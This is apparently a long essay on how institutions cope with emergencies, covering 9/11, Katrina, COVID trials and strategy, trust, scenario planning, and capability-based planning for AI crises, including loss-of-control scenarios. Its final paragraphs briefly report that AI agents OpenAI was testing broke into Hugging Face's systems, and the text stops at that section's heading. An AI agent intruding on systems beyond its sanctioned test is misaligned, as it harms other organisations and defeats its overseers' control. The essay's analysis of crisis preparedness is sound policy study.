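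The replacement came after the hours when most lives were at stake. The second tower fell 102 minutes after the first plane struck. Fire chiefs in the lobby of the North Tower decided at once that everyone should leave, but nobody told the emergency call operators. The operators mostly followed the standard advice for fires in tall buildings and told callers to stay where they were. A few broke protocol and advised callers to get out if they could.

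The loss of the centre does not explain this failure. The 9/11 Commission points out that the police and fire departments each considered themselves autonomous and were not prepared to coordinate fully in a major incident, even though the mayor had issued a directive on such coordination two months earlier.

How much the replacement improved the response is also unclear. SSRC's *Strength of a City*, an essay from a disaster research team, describes emergency work as continuing without interruption through the most intense phase of the crisis, even though the original centre was gone. This suggests that responders could manage for a while without it. The new centre probably mattered more in the following months of recovery and clearance.

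New York was fortunate that the attack destroyed only a small part of a very rich city and left the surrounding region intact. Katrina damaged an area of 90,000 square miles, so many of the obvious substitutes were lost along with the originals. Spare capacity is also of little use in an emergency unless someone has the authority to reassign it. After Katrina, some states sent National Guard units with mobile communications vans but allowed only their own troops to use them. According to GAO, several vans ended up parked at one site while other areas had no communications at all.

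### Fast learning from shared data

When COVID-19 reached Britain, doctors had no proven treatment for it, and many were giving patients plausible ones without knowing whether they helped. RECOVERY, a trial led from the University of Oxford, let the health service test treatments while caring for patients. The researchers drafted the protocol around 10 March 2020 and enrolled the first patient nine days later. By mid-June, more than 11,500 patients had joined at over 175 hospital organisations.

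The researchers kept the work for each hospital to a minimum:

1. A doctor obtained the patient's consent and filled in a short form online.
2. A computer assigned the patient at random either to usual care alone or to usual care plus one of the available drugs. For each patient given a particular drug, about two received usual care alone, and all the drugs shared this comparison group.
3. Staff filled in one more form when the patient left hospital or died, or after 28 days. National health records supplied much of the rest.
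4. An independent committee examined the accumulating results, which the researchers themselves could not see, and could recommend stopping part of the trial.

The researchers could add or drop a drug without starting again. They also chose a simple main outcome, whether the patient was alive after 28 days.

One of the drugs was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that suppresses the immune system. Experts disagreed about it because it might reduce the inflammation that damages the lungs but might also weaken the body's defence against the virus. In *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19*, the RECOVERY Collaborative Group (2021) reported that 482 of 2,104 patients given the drug died within 28 days (22.9%), compared with 1,110 of 4,321 who received usual care (25.7%). After adjustment for age, the death rate was 17% lower with the drug.

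The benefit depended on how ill the patient was:

| Breathing support when the patient joined | Died with dexamethasone | Died with usual care | Ratio of death rates, adjusted for age (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% | 0.64 (0.51–0.81) |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% | 0.82 (0.72–0.94) |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% | 1.19 (0.92–1.55) |

Among patients on ventilators, the drug prevented about one death for every eight people treated. Patients who needed no oxygen did not benefit and may have been harmed, though the confidence interval is also consistent with no effect.

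A small trial would have missed this. The likely size of chance differences between two groups is given by the standard error:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the proportions who died and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of patients. With 100 patients in each group, the standard error would have been about 6 percentage points, more than twice the real difference of 2.8 points. With RECOVERY's numbers of patients, it was about 1.1 points. No single hospital could have recruited that many patients in three months.

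The researchers announced the result on 16 June, and the health service adopted the treatment the same day. NHS England later estimated that by March 2021 dexamethasone had saved about 22,000 lives in the UK and a million worldwide. Those figures are projections from the trial, so they depend on assumptions about how many patients received the drug and how ill they were.

By late August 2020, doctors in the United States had given more than 70,000 patients convalescent plasma (the liquid part of blood from people who had recovered) under a national programme. This made the treatment widely available, but the programme had no randomised comparison group, so it could not establish whether plasma worked. The RECOVERY trial produced better evidence with far fewer patients. It randomly assigned about 11,500 people to receive plasma or not, and 24% died in each group.

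Speed and shared data can also mislead. On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study linking the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths, apparently based on the records of 96,000 patients worldwide. Within days the WHO paused its trial of the drug. Its authors retracted the study on 4 June because the company that supplied the data would not let independent reviewers examine them. RECOVERY's monitoring committee had checked that trial's results and advised the researchers to carry on. On 5 June the researchers announced that the drug did not reduce deaths. They reached a reliable answer because they had randomised their patients and could check their own records.

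The RECOVERY trial had advantages that other countries may lack. Britain has a national health service, and its chief medical officers wrote to hospitals urging them to enrol patients. Britain also had many patients because it had failed to contain the virus. New Zealand, with few cases, could not have run the trial in the spring of 2020. The trial helped doctors learn how to treat the disease but did not stop people from catching it, so the British health service held up in this one function while the country as a whole did badly.

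### Readiness to drop the plan

New Zealand, like Britain, entered 2020 with a plan for pandemic influenza. The 2017 plan's early phases were called "keep it out" and "stamp it out", and later phases covered managing an epidemic once it had spread. According to The Spinoff's summary of the first report of the country's Royal Commission on the pandemic, the plan was useful at the start but was not designed to be adapted as the response evolved. The Office of the Auditor-General concluded that the plan had "limited applicability" and described how officials developed measures specific to COVID-19 instead.

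Within a few weeks, New Zealand's government had changed its aim from slowing the epidemic to eliminating the virus from the country. It closed the border to most foreigners on 19 March, introduced a system of four alert levels two days later, and ordered a national lockdown from the end of 25 March. The country then had about 200 known cases and no deaths. On 8 June it had no known active cases, and the government lifted almost all restrictions except those at the border.

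The results were good by most measures. RNZ (2026), the national broadcaster, reports that both phases of the inquiry found that elimination saved lives. National output was above its pre-pandemic level from the third quarter of 2020 to the end of 2022, according to RNZ (2024). PHCC, a public health research centre, argues that because most lockdowns were short, New Zealanders lived under lighter restrictions on average in 2020 and 2021 than people in most countries that let the virus circulate. The centre is not neutral, since its director, Michael Baker, was a leading advocate of elimination, but others can check the comparison.

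New Zealand did this without being especially ready. 1News' *First phase of Royal Commission report into Covid-19 response released* (2024) reports that the inquiry found only "pockets of pandemic preparedness". Officials had weeks to invent much of their system for finding cases, whereas South Korea had spent the years after MERS building one.

They were slower to drop the elimination strategy that replaced it. In August 2021 the Delta variant, which spreads much more easily than earlier variants, reached Auckland. The government announced in early October that it would phase out elimination, and Auckland stayed under some form of lockdown until December, more than 100 days in all. The first phase of the Royal Commission of Inquiry into COVID-19 Lessons Learned criticised delays in moving away from elimination and found that the government had not signalled the change well in advance. The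 Commission's *Phase Two Main Report* (2026) describes how the difficulties compounded as more transmissible variants arrived and people grew tired of restrictions, and concludes that more comprehensive strategies "should have been in preparation much earlier".

A strategy that has worked may be harder to give up than one that never suited the problem. In March 2020, New Zealand's officials could see that an influenza plan did not suit the new virus. By 2021, elimination had kept the death toll extremely low for more than a year, the public largely supported it, and vaccination was still under way. There was a reasonable case for continuing it, since PHCC argues that the extra time let more people be vaccinated and probably saved lives. The commission's remedy is to present elimination as temporary from the outset, according to Science Media Centre's *Covid inquiry phase two*.

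Dropping the plan cannot alone explain New Zealand's success, because Britain dropped its influenza strategy in the same month. British ministers acted after hundreds of people had died. New Zealand had more warning, few land or sea connections it could not close, and no neighbour within a thousand miles. Tony Blakely, who chaired the first phase of the inquiry, told the Science Media Centre (2024) that distance was an advantage. Rose and colleagues' finding that island countries had far fewer excess deaths supports this.

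A deeper problem with treating this readiness as a virtue is that people often cannot tell until later whether an institution was being flexible or undisciplined, because that depends on whether the plan it abandoned was a bad one. If New Zealand's officials had thrown out the influenza plan and then failed to eliminate the virus, they would have faced an inquiry into why they had ignored it. It is easier to check in advance whether an institution has prepared a second strategy and said what evidence would make it switch. New Zealand had not prepared a strategy for leaving elimination or said what evidence would make it do so.

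### Trust

Governments could not easily enforce most of what they asked people to do about COVID-19, such as staying at home, reporting symptoms and getting vaccinated. People who trust the government are more likely to comply, and people who trust one another may expect others to comply too. The best-known test of this idea is *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, *The Lancet*, 2022).

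The researchers studied 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They examined infections per person separately from the infection-fatality ratio (the share of infected people who died), because a country can be good at preventing infection but poor at treating it, or the reverse.

The researchers first adjusted both outcomes for conditions that governments can do little about in an emergency. For infections, these included the season, national income, population density and how many people live at low altitude. For the fatality ratio, they included age, obesity, smoking and air pollution. The researchers then tested each outcome against 28 indicators, one at a time. With 28 tests at the usual 5% threshold, one or two would seem significant by chance, so they set a stricter threshold of 0.05 / 28, or about 0.0018.

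Neither the Global Health Security Index nor the Joint External Evaluation was associated with either outcome. The parts of the index that cover detection, prevention and response were not associated with them either. Government effectiveness was also not significant here, although it correlated strongly with lower mortality in Ledesma and colleagues' study.

Countries with more trust had fewer infections. Trust in government accounted for 7.4% of the variation between countries in infection rates, and interpersonal trust (the share of people who say that most people can be trusted) for 16.5%. To show what this might mean, the researchers calculated how many infections the world would have avoided if every country had at least as much trust as Denmark, which is at about the 75th percentile:

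- **Trust in government:** 12.9% fewer infections (uncertainty interval 5.7% to 17.8%).
- **Interpersonal trust:** 40.3% fewer infections (24.3% to 51.4%).

These figures hold only if trust causes the difference. They cannot be added together, because the two forms of trust were modelled as independent but probably overlap. Neither form was associated with the fatality ratio. That fits the theory, since trust might keep people from catching the virus but would help them less once they were in hospital. Among richer countries, where vaccines were widely available, those with more trust also vaccinated more of their people.

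The researchers call their study exploratory and say it was not designed to identify causes. Low interpersonal trust is closely correlated with income inequality and corruption, so testing the indicators one at a time cannot separate their effects. People in unequal countries may have caught the virus because they could not afford to stay at home, regardless of how much they trusted others. A correlation across countries also doesn't show that more trusting people within each country were more likely to avoid infection.

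The infection figures are model estimates, ranging from 1 per 1,000 people in China to 988 per 1,000 in Afghanistan, where testing was too limited for anyone to know the true number. The trust surveys date from 2017 to 2021, so some countries were surveyed after the pandemic had begun. In those countries, a good response to the pandemic may have produced the trust.

*Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* found lower COVID-19 mortality where average social trust had been higher. It used trust surveys from 2002 to 2018, so the pandemic could not have affected the answers. Comparing places within one country also removes some national differences, although US places with higher trust may still differ from others in income, health and politics.

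Trust also makes people follow bad or mild advice. Swedes are about as trusting as their Nordic neighbours, but their government relied more on recommendations in 2020 and imposed fewer restrictions. By the end of that year Sweden's reported death rate from COVID-19 was roughly ten times Norway's, though the gap in excess deaths narrowed considerably later. A government that relies on trust in a long emergency may also use it up. New Zealand's lockdowns had high levels of trust behind them "at least initially", according to the NZ Herald's *The Royal Commission of Inquiry into Covid-19 has released its first phase*. The mathematician Michael Plank, who advised the government during the pandemic, argues in Science Media Centre's *Learning from NZ's response to Covid-19* that prolonged lockdowns and vaccine mandates wore down social cohesion.

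### How much can success stories prove?

Apart from the Lancet study, the evidence here consists mostly of cases that became well known because they went well. Studies of such cases can identify features that successful institutions share, but it is hard to know whether those features matter without knowing how common they were among institutions that did badly. Suppose that 80% of the agencies that did well in disasters had let junior staff act alone. If only 20% of the agencies that did badly had also done so, the feature would deserve attention. If 75% had, a planner could learn almost nothing from it.

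An institution that did well in several emergencies may have been lucky rather than resilient. If 64 equally capable agencies each had an even chance of doing well in any emergency, about eight would have a perfect record after three, and their leaders would give a researcher convincing reasons for it. Luck also played a part in the real cases. New York's emergency managers had chosen Pier 92 for a drill on 12 September, to practise handing out medicine after a biological attack, so they already had a large building in mind. New Zealand was helped by its geography.

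Hindsight affects which details get told. The 9/11 Commission acknowledges "the unfair perspective afforded by hindsight" before its account of the rescue. Criticism of the operations centre's location depends less on hindsight, since people had objected to it before the attack. The story of the Coast Guard pilot is harder to assess, because other officers may have abandoned their assigned missions that week for something less useful, and an agency's reviewers have little reason to record it.

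Comparisons within a single emergency are more informative, because the institutions faced the same event. The Coast Guard and FEMA both responded to Katrina, and British and American researchers both had to test treatments for the same disease. These comparisons are still imperfect. For example, FEMA, unlike the Coast Guard, has no fleet of helicopters, and its job was to coordinate others.

On this evidence, the five features rank as follows, from best supported to least:

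1. **Fast learning from shared data.** Randomisation rules out most explanations for the lower death rate other than the drug, and the steps from the trial to the patients are well documented. It is less certain that a country without a national health service could do the same.
2. **Authority to act without waiting.** The Coast Guard began rescuing people within hours while other agencies were waiting for decisions. The effect was large, but so was the service's advantage in training and equipment, and the lack of coordination over New Orleans was a real cost.
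3. **Trust.** The association appears across many countries and within the United States, and there is a plausible mechanism. No study cited here shows that raising trust before an emergency reduces the harm.
4. **Spare capacity and substitutes.** It is clear how New York replaced its centre, but not how much the replacement improved the response.
5. **Readiness to drop the plan.** New Zealand's first change of strategy had the help of distance and early warning, its second came late, and Britain changed strategy too with much worse results.

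The ranking reflects how well researchers have been able to study each feature, not how much it matters. Researchers can easily randomise drug treatments, but they can't randomly assign governments to keep or abandon their plans, so a low rank may only mean that good evidence is hard to get.

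## How should effort be divided between specific plans and general capacity?

A ministry that spends its money rehearsing one scenario has less left for trained staff, communications and spare equipment. How it should divide the money depends largely on transfer, which is how much a plan helps in circumstances it did not assume. Even modest transfer can make a specific plan a better investment than general capacity when it would otherwise be a poor one. Hardly anyone seems to have measured transfer, though doing so would settle many of the disagreements about plans and capacity.

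### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known case for general capacity. On 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at Three Mile Island, he wrote to the journal *American Scientist* to defend an article in which he had argued that trying to eliminate risk is itself dangerous. Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, contrasted anticipation, which means preventing harms before they occur, with resilience, the capacity to overcome unexpected difficulties afterwards. Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) developed the contrast into a general theory. Taken together, the letter and the book argue roughly as follows:

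1. People can imagine far more dangers than will ever occur, and cannot be certain which ones will.
2. The same acts and objects bring both safety and harm. A precaution against one danger may therefore create another, or cost people a benefit that would have made them safer.
3. Guarding against every conceivable danger uses up the resources that people need to respond to the one that arrives.
4. People learn to cope by making small mistakes and correcting them. If no part of a system ever faces a risk, the whole system loses the ability to adapt.
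5. Societies should therefore usually rely more on resilience than on anticipation.

Wildavsky recommended a balance between anticipation and resilience, writing in the letter that leaving everything to resilience would overload the capacity to respond. He would guard against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the rest as they came. For energy policy, this meant keeping several sources of power, so that no single failure would be disastrous. Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of the book, summarises its main exception to favouring resilience, which is that anticipation is better when people can predict a change well and know what to do about it. If they have only one of the two, Wildavsky still leaned towards resilience.

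One reason to make specific plans is that some harms are too severe to leave to trial and error, which works only if people survive the error. Even a pandemic that most people survive can kill hundreds of thousands before anyone learns from it. Another reason is that some preparations, such as South Korea's procedure for approving tests quickly, take longer to set up than an emergency allows. Preparing for a few scenarios is worth the money if planners can identify ones that are likely or severe enough, and if the preparations also help when the details turn out differently.

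Wildavsky could accept the first two of these premises, but he doubts that planners can pick the right scenarios or that their preparations will fit what happens.

Short accepts that people must take some risks to become safer, but thinks Wildavsky goes too far. Wildavsky infers from rising life expectancy and falling danger that the benefits of new technology must outweigh its hazards. Short replies that some of the improvement came from governments that monitored public health and acted in advance, which is anticipation. He also objects that Wildavsky counts total benefits and harms but pays little attention to how they are distributed. People injured by someone else's experiment may not be consoled by what society learned from it. Wildavsky's backup systems help only if they do not all fail together, as the wrongly configured generators at River Bend would have.

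The evidence for the theory is also thin. Boin, Comfort and Demchak (2010), in *The Rise of Resilience*, write that the book won much praise but "never inspired much empirical work". They add that the capacity to respond rapidly depends critically on earlier investment in resources, training and relationships between organisations. Someone has to decide beforehand what to train for, so resilience requires some anticipation.

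Wildavsky's distinction between anticipation and resilience does not quite match the one between specific plans and general capacity. A plan for evacuating a flooded city is part of resilience because it takes effect after the harm has begun, but planners had to anticipate the flood to write it. When only the kind of event is foreseeable, his test of predictability favours anticipation for the kind, provided that planners know of something useful to do about it, and resilience for the circumstances.

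### Planning without agreed probabilities

Governments commonly rank risks by likelihood and impact, and prepare for those at the top. The simplest ranking uses expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. This works well for house fires, because insurers have records of millions of them.

Ranking risks by expected loss works badly when experts disagree about the probability. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $100 billion. One expert puts the chance at 1 in 100 a year, and another at 1 in 100,000. The expected loss is $1 billion a year for the first expert and $1 million for the second, so the same risk could come near the top of the list or near the bottom. A probability cut-off makes the disagreement matter more, because assessors have to estimate the probability before they can decide whether to consider the risk at all. *Capability-Based Planning for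 AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that its assessors consider less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year.

In the RAND study *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) advise planners facing deep uncertainty to look for a robust strategy rather than the best strategy for one forecast. Their definition of deep uncertainty includes disagreement about how the system works and how to value the outcomes, as well as about probabilities. A robust strategy does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures and by the standards of people with different values.

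They measure this by regret, the difference between how a strategy performs in a particular future and how the best available strategy would have performed there:

$$\text{Regret}(j,f) = \max_{j'} \text{Performance}(j',f) - \text{Performance}(j,f)$$

Here $j$ is the strategy, $f$ is the future, and $j'$ ranges over the available strategies. A robust strategy has low regret in most futures. Analysts can also divide regret by the best possible performance, because falling $100 short matters more to someone who could have earned $200 than to someone who could have earned $1 million.

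Lempert and colleagues use a computer to generate hundreds to millions of futures and search them for cases in which a strategy fails. They tried the method on sustainable development over the 21st century and found that no fixed strategy was robust. The robust strategies were adaptive, meaning that decision-makers choose what to do now and decide in advance which signs would make them change course. New Zealand had not decided on such signs in advance when it had to abandon its elimination strategy.

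The method still requires some judgement about likelihood, because somebody has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include. Lempert and colleagues warn that the method is most vulnerable when this set of futures is too narrow. They also accept that probabilities can be useful late in an analysis, once only a few uncertainties matter, if analysts check how wrong the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. The same check is sensible for any risk ranking, including one based on expected loss.

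### What transfer is worth

An invented example shows how much depends on transfer. Suppose that an incident of a known kind is coming and that it could happen in any of 20 equally likely circumstances, each of which would do the same damage. A government can afford one of two things:

- **A specific plan** for one of the 20, which would cut losses by 80% if that scenario occurred.
- **General capacity**, which would cut losses by 15% in all 20.

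If the plan is useless in the other 19 circumstances, it saves 80% one time in 20, or 4% on average. General capacity saves 15% and is clearly better. But suppose the plan is 20% as effective elsewhere as it is in its own scenario. It then cuts losses by 16% in each of the other 19, and its average saving is:

$$\frac{80\% + 19 \times 16\%}{20} = 19.2\%$$

Now the plan is better. If $t$ is the transfer, the average saving is $4\% + 76\% \times t$, which equals 15% when $t$ is just over 14%.

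| Effectiveness elsewhere, as a share of effectiveness in the planned scenario | Average saving from the plan | Average saving from general capacity |
|---|---|---|
| −5% (the plan does slight harm) | 0.2% | 15% |
| 0% | 4% | 15% |
| 10% | 11.6% | 15% |
| 14.5% | 15% | 15% |
| 20% | 19.2% | 15% |

The top row shows a plan that misleads. If following it in the wrong circumstances increases losses by just 4%, this almost cancels what it saves in the right ones.

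Two people could therefore reach opposite conclusions only because one puts transfer at 10% and the other at 20%. Much of the dispute between planners and their critics may be a factual disagreement of this kind, which exercises and past emergencies could in principle resolve. It makes more sense to estimate transfer separately for each part of a plan than for the whole, since Britain's draft influenza bill transferred well to COVID-19, while South Korea's rule of putting every patient in hospital did harm.

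The specific plan would also be the better choice, even with no transfer, if the government had reason to think that its chosen scenario had more than about a 19% chance of occurring, instead of 5%. Ranking risks by likelihood is therefore worthwhile when forecasts are accurate enough to distinguish between those two probabilities.

The best choice in this example also depends on the decision rule. With no transfer, a government that chose general capacity would have no regret in 19 circumstances, but in the remaining one it would have saved 15% when it could have saved 80%, a regret of 65 points. A government that chose the plan would never have a regret of more than 15 points. A well-known rule, associated with the statistician L. J. Savage, is to minimise the largest possible regret. Under that rule the government would choose the plan, although general capacity does better in 19 cases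 out of 20. Lempert and colleagues draw on Savage's rule but caution that it can be too sensitive to unlikely events with large consequences. General capacity is the better choice here by their own standard, which is low regret across a wide range of futures.

#### When one scenario is much worse than the others

The calculation so far assumes that all 20 circumstances do equal damage. If the planned scenario would do ten times as much damage as each of the others, the plan saves about 28% of expected losses even if it doesn't help in any other scenario, compared with 15% for general capacity. The plan saves more than general capacity once its scenario is about 4.4 times as bad as each of the others. This is a good argument for planning in detail for the worst cases, as Wildavsky would have done with the most dangerous evils. But it works only if planners know which scenario is the worst,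 and they can misjudge this, as Britain's risk assessors did when they assumed that any new disease other than influenza would be minor.

#### When a plan needs general capacity to work

The example also assumes that someone is ready to carry out the plan. Louisiana's transport department was not ready before Katrina. If a plan achieves only a quarter of its potential without general capacity, then with transfer of 20%, the plan alone saves 4.8% on average, while general capacity alone still saves 15%. If general capacity also removes 15% of the losses the plan leaves when the government has both, the two together save about 31%, much more than the sum of their separate effects.

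Buying both costs twice as much as buying one, so the combination should be compared with twice as much general capacity. If a second instalment of general capacity removed another 15% of the remaining losses, the total saving would be about 28%, slightly less than the combination achieves. With no transfer, however, the combination would save only about 18%. The government in this example should therefore buy general capacity first. It should spend the next instalment on a plan only if transfer exceeds the same break-even point as before, just over 14%.

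### The US Target Capabilities List

Capability-based planning is meant to provide some of the benefits of both approaches. Planners write a range of scenarios, list the tasks responders would have to perform in each, and group the tasks into capabilities. They then decide how much of each capability they need, compare that with what they have, and spend money on the gaps. Planners use the scenarios to identify what would be useful and need not expect any of them to happen.

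The US Department of Homeland Security did this for the whole country after the attacks of September 2001. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005) describes how the department used 15 National Planning Scenarios to draw up more than 1,600 tasks. It then grouped the roughly 300 critical tasks into 36 target capabilities, such as search and rescue, emergency public information and "mass prophylaxis" (preventive treatment for a whole population). No town had to have all 36, since it could rely on its neighbours or the federal government for some.

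The Department of Homeland Security's *Target Capabilities List* (2007) had grown to 37 capabilities drawn from nearly 4,800 tasks. It attached measures to them, such as whether officials tell people to stay indoors within 15 minutes of an order to do so, and whether they complete an evacuation with advance warning within 72 hours. These are much closer to measuring performance than the yes-or-no questions in the Global Health Security Index, although the department described them as guides, not standards.

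#### Twelve terrorist attacks and three natural disasters

Twelve of the 15 scenarios were terrorist attacks. The others were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. The set included separate attacks with a blister agent, a nerve agent, a toxic industrial chemical and an exploding chlorine tank, but it had no industrial accidents and no floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster.

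The Department of Homeland Security said it included extra terrorism scenarios to make up for the country having less operational experience of terrorism. Its officials also told GAO that they had left out events that already had well-tested responses, and that they had considered consequences rather than probabilities because the likelihood of terrorist attacks was so uncertain. Some state and local officials doubted that the scenarios were plausible and questioned why so many concerned terrorism. GAO wanted the department to take likelihood into account, and could not see how the department would otherwise decide which gaps to fill first.

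It was reasonable to choose scenarios for their variety, but 12 of the 15 are attacks, and the four chemical attacks require many of the same capabilities. If planners count how many scenarios call for each capability, one that is useful in chemical attacks is counted four times. This gives more weight to whatever appears most often in the set, even if the planners refuse to assign probabilities.

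The bias seems to have distorted the resulting list less than one might expect. GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities applied to all hazards. Homeland security officials calculated that responders would have to perform about 80% of the tasks whatever the scenario. One expert told GAO that the response at the Pentagon in 2001 had combined familiar routines for handling a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and a crowd.

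The bias did show in the six capabilities that were specific to terrorism. Five were for preventing attacks and one was for protecting infrastructure. They included every capability in the prevention category, so the list had nothing for preventing accidents. GAO explained this by pointing out that intelligence can stop a terrorist attack but nothing can stop a hurricane. But inspections can prevent some chemical leaks, and planners might have noticed this if they had included an industrial accident.

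The spending was more lopsided. GAO reported that the department's agencies had awarded $11.3 billion to state and local governments over four years, primarily to prepare for terrorism. State and local officials thought this emphasis was too heavy and looked for equipment they could also use in more common emergencies. GAO released its report on 11 August 2005, 18 days before Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana.

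The 80% figure is the closest thing here to a measurement of transfer, but it measures how many tasks the scenarios share, not how well a team trained for one scenario would perform in another. The remaining 20% can decide the outcome. Large-scale testing was only one of many tasks in early 2020, but South Korea was ready for it and Britain was not. GAO's results show a more useful pattern, in which different emergencies require similar capabilities for response but different ones for prevention. If that holds generally, governments should put more of their scenario-specific effort into prevention and more of their general effort into response.

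The federal government later replaced the list with a set of "core capabilities". The *Crosswalk of Target Capabilities to Core Capabilities* matched each of the 37 target capabilities to one of these, though a few matches were unclear.

### Applying the method to AI

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues, working in a programme run by Arcadia Impact, published the most systematic attempt to apply capability-based planning to AI. They wanted a method for comparing capabilities across several types of crisis, whereas other work, such as RAND's planning for loss of control, examines one type closely.

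#### Choosing the scenarios

They chose four classes of scenario and described each with three yes-or-no distinctions, or axes:

| Class | Axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control of an AI system | Is access to the capability concentrated or spread out? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun to improve itself repeatedly? |
| Concentration of power | Does anyone intend the outcome? Does the actor have authority to use the capability in this way? Does a human approve the decisive action? |
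| AI and biological threats | Intended? Authorised? Concentrated? |
| AI and cyberattacks | Intended? Concentrated? Approved by a human? |

Three axes give eight combinations per class, and the team aimed to find a scenario for each, choosing the most severe if several fitted. Across four classes this would give 32 scenarios, but the paper refers to 28 in one place and 29 in another.

Committing to the axes in advance makes it harder to fill the set with variations on one fear, as happened with the US scenarios. The set still isn't neutral, because someone had to choose the four classes and the axes, and the preference for severe cases means that a capability useful mainly in smaller incidents will score badly. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that a different team would have chosen a different set.

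#### Rating the capabilities

They define a capability as a function applied to a target. "Contain" is a function and "deployment" is a target, so "contain × deployment" means cutting off an AI system that is already in use. They listed 65 such pairs. For each capability $c$ in each scenario $s$, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, which they call gates, and then gives two scores from 1 to 3:

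| Rating | What the rater decides |
|---|---|
| Applicable ($A$) | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? If not, the rater stops here. |
| Deployable ($D$) | Could a competent government put it to use in time without having prepared for it? |
| Necessary ($N$) | Would the response fail without it, because nothing else could realistically replace it? |
| Effectiveness ($E$) | From 1, no noticeable difference, to 3, a change in the course of the crisis |
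| Externalities ($X$) | From 1, only money and effort, to 3, harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were hardly at risk |

Each scenario also has a severity ($S$) of 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe or 3 for a threat to human existence.

The right rating can depend on timing, since cutting off a model on the first day may work even if doing so a month later would not. Raters therefore divide the scenario into stages and rate the capability at the first stage where it is needed, a well-meaning government would know it should act, and the action could still reach its target.

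#### Choosing what to fund first

Governments can then apply whichever decision rule suits their aims. The "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is applicable, at least partly effective and not severely harmful to others:

$$\text{No-regret}(c) = \left|\{\, s : A_{cs} = 1,\ E_{cs} \ge 2,\ X_{cs} \le 2 \,\}\right|$$

The vertical bars mean "the number of". For instance, suppose raters consider the power to suspend a model in three invented scenarios. In the first, criminals are using a hosted model to design a pathogen, and suspending it stops them with moderate side effects ($E = 3$, $X = 2$). In the second, suspension would work, but patients would die because hospitals depend on the model ($E = 3$, $X = 3$). In the third, the criminals have downloaded their own copy, so suspending the hosted version makes no difference ($E = 1$). Only the first scenario counts, so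 the capability scores one out of three.

Four other rules use the same ratings:

- **Decisive-only** counts scenarios where the capability changes the course of the crisis ($E = 3$, $X \le 2$).
- **Do-no-harm** counts those where it helps and costs only money and effort ($E \ge 2$, $X = 1$).
- **Load-bearing** counts those where it helps and has no substitute ($N = 1$, $E \ge 2$).
- **Worst-case** applies the load-bearing rule only to threats to human existence ($S = 3$).

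The name "no-regret" is misleading under Lempert and colleagues' definition of regret, which compares a strategy with the best alternative. This rule assesses each capability alone and leaves out the cost of building it. A government could fund a capability with a high score and later regret not having spent the money on something better. Mengesha and colleagues say their ratings provide an order of priority, not a way to allocate a budget.

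#### The pilot

The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. Two coordination capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under every rule except the decisive-only one. Mobilising institutions met that rule in only 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed systems met it in 32%, the highest share of any capability. On these ratings, coordination helps in many crises but is rarely decisive.

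For all but one of the 13, governments would generally have to prepare in advance. The gap between what a scenario required and what a government could improvise was widest for loss of control (62%) and concentration of power (57%). It was narrower for biological threats (38%) and cyberattacks (36%), where existing agencies could do more. Four capabilities were needed only in threats to human existence, and all four involved containing computing power, models, deployed systems or infrastructure.

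In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were all indispensable. If that is right, a partly prepared government might be little better off than an unprepared one. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them would work would be $0.9^{12}$, or about 28%.

This also complicates the advice to start with capabilities that are useful in most scenarios. In a crisis that requires 12 capabilities, having the two most widely useful ones would achieve nothing without the other ten. Building capabilities one at a time helps sooner in biological scenarios, where few were indispensable. A government that wanted to be ready for loss of control would have to fund most of the capabilities, and would see little benefit until nearly all of them were in place.

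But the pilot is too small to support decisions of that size. It covers a fifth of the capabilities and has at most two ratings for each, too few to show how far a larger group of experts would agree. No government has contained an AI system that had escaped human control, so the ratings for that scenario are informed guesses. The "necessary" ratings are especially uncertain, because raters may not think of a substitute that responders would find under pressure, such as New York's ship terminal.

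Coordination may also have done well partly because of the method. Almost any serious crisis requires institutions to work together, and a capability has to be only partially effective to meet the no-regret rule. When rating each capability, raters also had to assume that the capabilities it hands over to were already in place, and mobilising an agency looks more useful if the agency is assumed to be able to do its job.

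Mengesha and colleagues say they do not hold strongly to these results and present them as a demonstration of the method. A complete set of ratings would take thousands of expert judgements. They suggest that the work could be done as part of the UK's National Capabilities Assessment or the US list, although Washington has replaced that list. They also recommend two inexpensive steps that governments could take now: naming a lead institution for each class of AI crisis, and checking whether officials have working contacts at AI developers, suppliers and foreign regulators. These steps need much less evidence to justify them than an expensive system for cutting off computing power, because little is lost if they prove unnecessary.

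## How well did responders cope with the AI incidents of 2026?

Mengesha and colleagues had to guess how well most of their capabilities would work in an AI crisis. Three events in the second half of 2026 provide some evidence, though none was as severe as the crises in their scenarios. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face. From September, cyberattacks by people using AI agents rose sharply. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their models had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet.

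Experts had foreseen the kind of event in each case. Responders did best with measures that worked regardless of the details, such as replacing every password that might have leaked. They were slowest at recognising what they were dealing with. OpenAI's staff received an alert about the agents two weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face began, traced it to the right test and let the test continue.

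### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

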